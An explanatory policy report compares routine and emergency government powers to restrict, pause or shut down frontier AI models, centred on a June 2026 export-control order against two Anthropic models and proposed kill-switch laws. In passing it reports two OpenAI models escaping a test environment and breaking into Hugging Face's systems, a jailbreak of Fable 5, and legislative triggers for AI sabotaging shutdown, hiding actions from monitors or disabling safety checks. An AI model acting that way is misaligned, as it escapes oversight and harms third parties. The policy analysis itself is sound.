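# Routine versus emergency powers to restrict or pause frontier AI

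## What makes a power routine and what makes it an emergency power

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and asked OpenAI to offer a new model at first only to customers officials had approved. Lawmakers in Washington and London and the governor of California have proposed standing powers to restrict or shut down AI systems. A government could reserve such powers for catastrophes or make their use a routine step in bringing a model to market.

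The word "frontier" has no exact boundary. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) applies it to highly capable models that could plausibly have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who warned that binding regulation would need a much more precise one.

### What companies and officials can do to a model

The available restrictions range from mild to total. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted them into five groups. A developer can restrict users by blocking some accounts or admitting only those on an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model, for instance by capping prompts per hour. It can restrict capabilities by filtering out code that looks like malware, reducing how much text the model can take into account, or stopping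 the model from setting itself new sub-goals. It can forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes applications. Finally, it can shut the model down. This last group includes pulling the model from the market, cutting power to the servers, destroying the model, and barring redeployment until an independent reviewer approves.

For the purpose of comparing powers, four terms are enough:

- A **capability restriction** is an order or rule that switches off or limits some functions or users of a model while the rest stays available.
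- A **deployment pause** is a temporary halt to offering a model to users, before or after its release.
- A **withdrawal** takes a released model off the market with no date set for its return.
- A **training pause** is a temporary halt to building or further training a model.

Routine and emergency powers differ a good deal in how much disruption they cause. A pause before release takes nothing away from users, because no one relies on the model yet, whereas a late withdrawal can break products that other firms have built on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, in both cases before much depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products use it. They also concede that restricting or withdrawing a model hardly works when anyone can download its weights,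 the numbers that make it up.

The developer can apply all of these restrictions itself, since it controls the servers, but a minister might hold the power instead. In Britain, the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let the Secretary of State shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency that carries a catastrophic risk. The House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026. California's plan would give the power to state authorities and extends to training, as the newspaper Al Bayan reported in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain a grave danger. Officials can also ask a developer to act. The request to OpenAI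 came from two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, according to Quartz (2026).

### Two questions in one contrast

The distinction between routine and emergency powers combines two questions. The first is whether a law or published rule specified in advance who holds the power, what limits apply, and what trigger (an event, test result or finding) permits or requires its use. The second is whether the holder uses the power regularly, so that people expect it. The two answers can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

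| | Used rarely, in a crisis | Used regularly |
|---|---|---|
| **Set out in advance** | *Pre-authorised emergency power.* Example: the shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | *Routine power.* Example: a mandatory review before every release |
| **Not set out in advance** | *Improvised emergency order.* Example: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models | *Unwritten gating.* Example: the vetted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |

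An improvised emergency order is one that officials issue in a crisis, under a law not written for the purpose and with no published procedure. One example is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which rested on export-control law. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not check its users' nationality at scale. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in an essay that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when to use it or by what standard (summarised in Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026).

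A law creating a pre-authorised emergency power sets out in advance who holds it, what triggers it and what limits it, in the hope that it will rarely be used. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend or shut down a system after determining that one of the listed grave incidents had occurred.

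A routine power is one that its holder uses on a published schedule or at a published threshold, so its use is expected. The clearest example would be a rule that no frontier model may go on sale before a public body has reviewed it. The United States has no such power at the federal level. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to build a framework for vetting models, but it expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

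Unwritten gating is hard to classify as either routine or emergency. In late June, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to about twenty companies, before the framework for vetting existed. OpenAI said it had staggered the rollout at the government's request, Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request is unlikely to have surprised the company, though, because according to the same article OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order.

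It is unclear how regular the practice is. The Information (2026) described a "new normal", but its other example was Anthropic's decision in April to share its Mythos model only with selected partners, and two cases are too few to establish a norm. The practice did have some documented basis, since Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. But nobody had published a test that a model must pass or a rule on who may hold it back.

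The two questions matter because they point to different remedies, even though both critics may well say that they want the power to be "routine". Someone who objects to the June order because it had no standard and no procedure wants a statute, and a statute for emergencies would be enough. But someone who objects because the order was unexpected wants the power to be used regularly, and a statute that goes unused for ten years might not help.

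Powers also differ in how fully they are set out in advance. A bill can name the person who gives the order but be vague about when they may give it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes current proposals for leaving unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, but none of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

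### Two hard cases

A restriction tied to a published threshold that almost no model crosses would count as an emergency power if frequency were the only test. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a Critical level of hacking ability. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, did not reach it. According to Fortune, the model found the beginnings of an exploit in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. A restriction tied to a threshold like this may go unused through many releases and then apply to a single model.

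A restriction triggered when a model crosses a testing threshold is better counted as routine if the testing happens at every release and a crossing leads to the restriction without anyone first declaring a crisis. Observers who have read the threshold then know in advance which results will lead to a restriction, even if those results are rare. This is pre-commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to act in a stated way when a stated condition holds. The AI Kill Switch Act works differently, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and then "may" give an order. Both steps involve judgement, so people would learn something from an order about the Secretary's judgement as well as about the model.

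O'Brien and colleagues made a similar distinction between automatic and manual triggers. They favoured automatic triggers when a failure unfolds quickly or a company wants to keep reliably to thresholds it has committed to, and manual ones when the thresholds might miss the problem or the decision needs careful thought. A published threshold is a poor guide to what officials will do when it does not bind them. With GPT-5.6, the government asked for a restricted release even though Sol had stayed below OpenAI's threshold.

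A weakness of this classification is that it assumes people can agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm a crossing. If a crossing is disputed, someone has to decide whether it happened, which brings back much of the discretion.

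The other hard case is an emergency power that its holder rehearses every month. Sobel's amendment before the UK Parliament would require data-centre operators to hold "regular emergency exercises" so that they can safely receive and carry out a shutdown order, but it doesn't say how often. Al Bayan reported that under the Californian plan, independent technical bodies would periodically test the shutdown procedures, including whether a model can resist them or copy parts of itself to other servers.

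Drills do not make an emergency power routine, because they test the staff, communication lines and switches without using the authority itself. No minister makes a finding about a model, and no customer loses access. If a drill took a live model offline for an hour on the first Monday of each month, that scheduled deployment pause would be a routine restriction in its own right, and the emergency power would remain in reserve. The two kinds of outage might look identical to a customer except for their schedule.

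### From company toolkits to state capacity

Systematic work on preparing such responses is recent. In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues found some applied research on catastrophic AI risk that dealt with assessments before release, but very little public work on what to do afterwards. They proposed "deployment corrections", adapted from how cyber-security teams handle incidents. A developer would prepare by modelling threats, setting triggers and deciding who has the authority to act. It would then monitor the model in use, restrict it when needed, and afterwards repair it, restore service and review what went wrong.

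One scenario in the paper illustrates the intended scale of response. A company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and users discover that this makes autonomous agents practical. Journalists then reveal that political opponents of a small nation's government have been using such agents to try to destabilise it. The company's security team restores the old cap for everyone except pre-approved customers with safety-critical needs, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later, once further safeguards are in place. The company makes every decision, and public agencies are only told about it. The paper openly acknowledges the weak point, which is that a firm that restricts its own model risks its reputation, its revenue and perhaps a lawsuit, and less careful rivals may overtake it.

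Later work shifted its focus from companies to governments. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published work on AI security incidents in September 2025, and a month later the RAND Corporation argued for planning against a loss of control over AI systems.

In March 2026 Chatham House, the London policy institute, argued for "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" arrangements, which negotiators draft in calm times and bring into force when a crisis creates the political will. Its precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A full draft of the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, had been ready for years before governments accepted it. Such a draft works only if states already agree on its scope and main obligations, it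 is modular enough to fit whatever crisis arrives, and existing bodies can enforce it.

For domestic law, Chatham House recommended contingency powers, including temporary operational restrictions, that take effect automatically when pre-defined triggers are met and remain subject to the courts and to strict transparency. It doubted that improvised measures would be quick enough. The June order was improvised and still fast enough, since Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its model down. But the order relied on a cooperative company that could shut the model off, and no such company would control an AI system spreading across rented servers.

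Mengesha and colleagues, writing in August 2026, tried to work out what a government would need to be able to do in close to thirty scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber-attacks. They list 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, they ask whether the capability would help, whether the response would fail without it, what harm it would do to others, and whether a competent government could improvise it.

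In a pilot they rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. All but one required preparation beforehand. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with only 11 of those 12 might in effect be unable to respond. The ratings are the research team's own judgements, with at most two per capability, and the team treats the results as tentative. Even without the scores, the list of things a state would have to do, such as verifying a developer's claims or compelling a cut-off, is useful.

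The newer work therefore changed who is supposed to act. Frontier developers had adopted "if-then commitments", under which finding a dangerous capability triggers a stated safety measure. Mengesha and colleagues object that a developer's thresholds trigger only the developer's own measures, and that a firm with duties to its shareholders cannot bear the cost of stopping alone. Someone else needs legal authority before the threshold is crossed. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives still uses the older term "graduated deployment-corrections framework", three years after O'Brien and colleagues proposed it for companies.

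These arguments support the upper row of the table, setting powers out in advance, but they bear much less on the columns. Chatham House wants its arrangements to stay dormant until a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers. Their method identifies what a government should be able to do, not when it should do it. Neither considers how people will interpret an intervention.

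That interpretation may matter as much as the restriction. A signal is what observers infer from an action about what the actor knows. If a government suddenly pauses a model, investors, employees and users may conclude that it has learned of some danger, whether or not it has. The alarm cost is the harm caused by what people infer from an intervention, apart from any direct harm from the restriction. The question is which of the four cells each kind of restriction should go in, from a capability restriction to a training pause, and how that choice changes what people infer when someone uses the power.

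## An improvised emergency order: the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

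Officials knew the release was coming. Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers also helped the company attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, for thousands of hours in total.

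### From a phone call to a shutdown

The order began with a report from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models through a cloud service. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5, and the company told the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, relayed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

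On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to an Anthropic source, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Anthropic did not take them down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

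Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attach the 90-minute deadline to the letter. In Axios' timeline, the deadline was part of an informal demand made in the earlier phone call, and Anthropic let it pass. The company shut down the models only after the legal order arrived by letter. The shutdown came about nine hours after the call and less than five hours after the letter.

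Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time.

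The order was formally a capability restriction, since American citizens could have kept their access. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore suspended both models for all users, which turned the restriction into a withdrawal, and left its older models running.

On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

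The controls were in force for 18 days, the figure that Spencer Fane and Rasser both use, and Fable 5's users waited 19 days to regain access. Rasser dates the return of public access to 30 June, but Anthropic's post gives 1 July.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government explained the order piecemeal, often through unnamed officials. Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, focused instead on the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,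 to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration issued the order reluctantly.

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Several sources added that the government had told Anthropic to expect this release to be the first test case for the executive order of 2 June. Semafor also reported Chinese access to Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*), but could not establish how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

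Some of these reasons concern the model and others concern the company's behaviour, so a better safeguard would address complaints about the jailbreak but do little to reassure officials who had stopped trusting Anthropic. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to make a fix. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never declined to fix anything and that the first call included no details it could act on.

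Anthropic replied publicly on the evening of the order that the finding was narrow. It said that the results it had seen were minor, that other public models could produce them without any jailbreak, and that no tester had found a method that broadly defeats Fable 5's safeguards. It doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

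Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to the procedure and to how little it took to trigger the order. A statute would address the first objection, but if it let officials recall a model over any narrow jailbreak, the second would remain.

The factual dispute is over how much of the model's hacking ability the jailbreak exposed. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, so a jailbreak that gave the public that ability would have been serious. Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had done so. Anthropic's later tests suggested otherwise, because several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in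 Amazon's report.

Those tests come from an interested party, but outside specialists tended to agree. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* counts nearly 80 signatories. Spencer Fane counts more than 80 and reports that they called the threat overstated.

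The government's case is harder to weigh because it has not laid out its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body, was responsible for that work. Anthropic says that researchers from that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, either the centre reached that view after the order, or the order was based on something other than the quality of the safeguards.

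### The terms of release

US officials told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

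The classifier was only part of what Anthropic agreed to. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments from the company: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments go well beyond fixing one jailbreak, and officials gained continuing influence over later releases through the order, whether or not they had planned to.

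Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. They also say the exact terms of the commitments are undisclosed, so a customer deciding whether to rely on Fable 5 could not tell what would count as a breach.

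### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls the export of civilian technology with military uses. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a given kind of transaction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

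The department relied on the "deemed export" rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule applies only if there is a "release", and lawyers disagree about whether answering someone's prompt releases the model to them.

Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its users send in text and get text back without ever seeing the weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Giving the weights to a foreign employee of Anthropic, however, probably does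 count as a release. The rule on releases therefore fits a few people inside the company much better than the public.

The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, access starts to look like a transfer. The essay counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can with effort work back from it to the source code. This is a good argument from the text of the regulations, but in practice it holds only if distillation takes similar effort, and the essay gives no evidence on that.

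The letter had other weak points. One regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order also shut out Canadians and Britons. He also cited a provision of the statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they said the provision requires. Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. His answer describes how such letters normally work, but does not clearly explain how the department met the conditions of the emerging-technology provision.

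No other statute fit easily either. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the entry that would have covered model weights. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but its Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials".

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not win back ground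 lost to competitors during the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to strike down the order and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime.

Legion argued that the order went beyond every statute the government might invoke. It relied on the Berman Amendment and on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had drawn on that doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

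The court never ruled on Legion's claims. Legion voluntarily dropped them days after news broke that the government had rescinded the order, according to a 7 July report (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). A short order can easily end before a judge decides whether it is lawful. The government kept the option of issuing another, and the next company to receive such a letter will know no more than Anthropic did about whether it is lawful.

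### What observers could not know

Six days into the shutdown, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The questions covered matters that one might expect a government to settle before taking a product away from its users.

They did not know what evidence the department had. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the agencies or contractors that had carried them out. Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But that reason does not apply to other things they asked for, such as when officials first raised their concern and whether they gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond.

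No one outside the government could identify the standard either. The members wanted to know whether the dangerous capability was unique to these models and whether the department had tested competitors' models in the same way. The closest answer came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at or above "Mythos level" would have to go through the administration. Other developers could not test a new model against that bar because it was described only by naming a competitor's product.

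The length of the shutdown was also unclear. "Until further notice" could have meant a weekend or a year, so firms that had built on Fable 5 had no basis for deciding whether to wait or rebuild on another model. The members asked for a timeline, the department's criteria for rescinding the order or granting a licence, and the name of the person who would decide. Sacks had said only that the next step was up to Anthropic.

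People guessed at what had not been explained. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". When the order ended, it became clear how long it had lasted and some of what was required to lift it, but the evidence and the standard behind it remained almost as obscure as before.

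### GPT-5.6 and the vetted rollout

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 in late June involved a request, not an order, to limit the rollout to vetted partners. According to *Thinking Outside the Box*, from the newsletter AI Central, this arrangement lasted twelve days after launch for Sol.

Twelve days is not very different from nineteen, but the disruption was much smaller because nobody had yet built a business on Sol and OpenAI had had time to prepare. OpenAI was still unhappy and said the government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

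Outsiders knew no more about the standard than they had in Anthropic's case, and it is unclear whether officials were applying the "Mythos level" bar. The informality also made the restriction harder to contest. Legion could sue over a letter that cited statutes, but a customer left off OpenAI's list could only object to a request between a government and a company.

The framework called for in the executive order of 2 June might not have clarified this. The order set a sixty-day deadline for a voluntary review, with up to thirty days of government access before a release. The director of the National Security Agency alone would decide which models the framework covers, using classified criteria, so a developer could cross the threshold without knowing where it was.

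The review also seemed less voluntary after the June shutdown. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer bypasses the voluntary review.

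## Powers written in advance: laws and proposals compared

Politicians, AI companies and policy groups have proposed about a dozen plans for standing powers over frontier models. Some would let an official shut a model down after something has gone wrong. Others would have models reviewed on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The reviews differ most in what happens when a model does badly, and in several of them the reviewer cannot stop the release.

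### Shutdown orders in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Lieu also pointed to the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

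The bill covers an AI system if the computing power behind it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers the system to outsiders, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test might exempt a new model, which earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close that gap through the yearly updates to the definitions that the bill requires.

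Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary may issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
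- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

Only the trigger for unintended damage sets a minimum amount of harm. If a coding agent switched off a safety check to finish a job sooner, that could count as a loss-of-control scenario, because the bill's examples include unauthorised changes to safety restrictions. The Secretary would still have to keep the order proportionate to the incident.

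The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An order could require the company to stop the model from answering requests, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The company would carry out the order. Officials would get no direct access to its servers and could not shut the system down themselves, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

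The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where it can how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. Anthropic gave its customers a fallback of this kind in June by leaving its older models running.

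A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and does not require the Secretary to lift one when the danger has passed. It also does not require drills, although companies must keep the technical ability to shut down.

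The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and Amazon's researchers had found the weakness in Fable 5 by testing it. The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case, because it began in a test and ended in another company's systems. Under the bill, red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, so an escape from that environment arguably falls outside the exclusion, but a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue otherwise. The bill also barely addresses models that a developer uses only internally, and the actions it lists do not include a training pause.

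Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to fast-track the bill. This required every senator's consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

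The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds would exempt most medical software, which answers part of Paul's objection. But a prescription tool built on a covered model would still stop working if that model were shut down. The problem with Kennedy's bill is that it leaves the decision to shut down with the company that would lose money by doing so. It guarantees that a switch exists but gives no public official the power to order its use.

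### Europe, Britain, California and China

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these designs that is already binding law. Its AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model when a company's documents do not show whether the company complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole Union. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation.

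Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can ask for a withdrawal without such an evaluation, as long as the withdrawal is necessary and appropriate. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. The two articles, which have applied since 2 August 2026, set no time limit on a restriction and require no drills.

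The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company before the Commission requests anything. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department in June ended in commitments, but only after the models had been offline for two weeks. In Europe, such talks could happen while users still have access.

Alex Sobel's amendment in the UK Parliament is unusual because it makes drills compulsory and covers data centres. Closing a data centre would stop everything that runs there, including unrelated firms' software, but it could work even if the AI developer refused to help or had lost control of the model.

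California is still at the planning stage. The governor issued an order on 18 September 2026, and recommendations are due on 18 November. The state has not yet decided how long a state-ordered shutdown could last, how a company could contest it, or what the penalties for defying it would be.

A 2025 proposal for China would fit advanced AI into the country's existing emergency cycle of prevention, warning, response and recovery. Developers would routinely test models for dangerous capabilities during the prevention and warning stages and plan graded safety measures in advance. The response stage would begin only in an emergency. The proposal is closer to a preparedness plan than to a statute specifying when a company must switch off a model.

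### Reviews before release

The voluntary review in President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives no official the power to refuse a release. Rasser argues that this voluntary approach failed by its own standards, because the same administration imposed the Anthropic restrictions ten days later. That judgment is a little unfair, since agencies had barely begun to build the framework. But the episode did show that a voluntary review leaves officials without a measured response if they decide a released model is dangerous.

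OpenAI published a plan for federal law on the same day. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analysed it provision by provision for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, developers would have to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluation before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would have real force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

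A bad evaluation could still hurt the developer under OpenAI's plan. Khan lists a procurement gate among the plan's requirements, and developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. But she points out that OpenAI states the liability rule as a single principle and never defines "severe risk", a term the evaluations depend on. Evaluators also have no agreed way to measure two of the dangers they would look for, loss of control and AI systems improving themselves.

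Eight days later, on 10 June, Anthropic published a much stronger proposal. Under it, the government would test models, somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft, and could block or reverse the deployment of any that failed. Two days later, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two of its own released models. Anthropic's complaint about the June order is consistent with its proposal, because the order followed no published test.

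The effect of a review requirement depends heavily on whether a model may go on sale if the reviewer misses the deadline. If it may, as OpenAI proposes, an understaffed agency would do little to keep unreviewed models off the market. Requiring the model to wait would prevent this, but a developer could then lose months through no fault of its own because the agency lacks staff.

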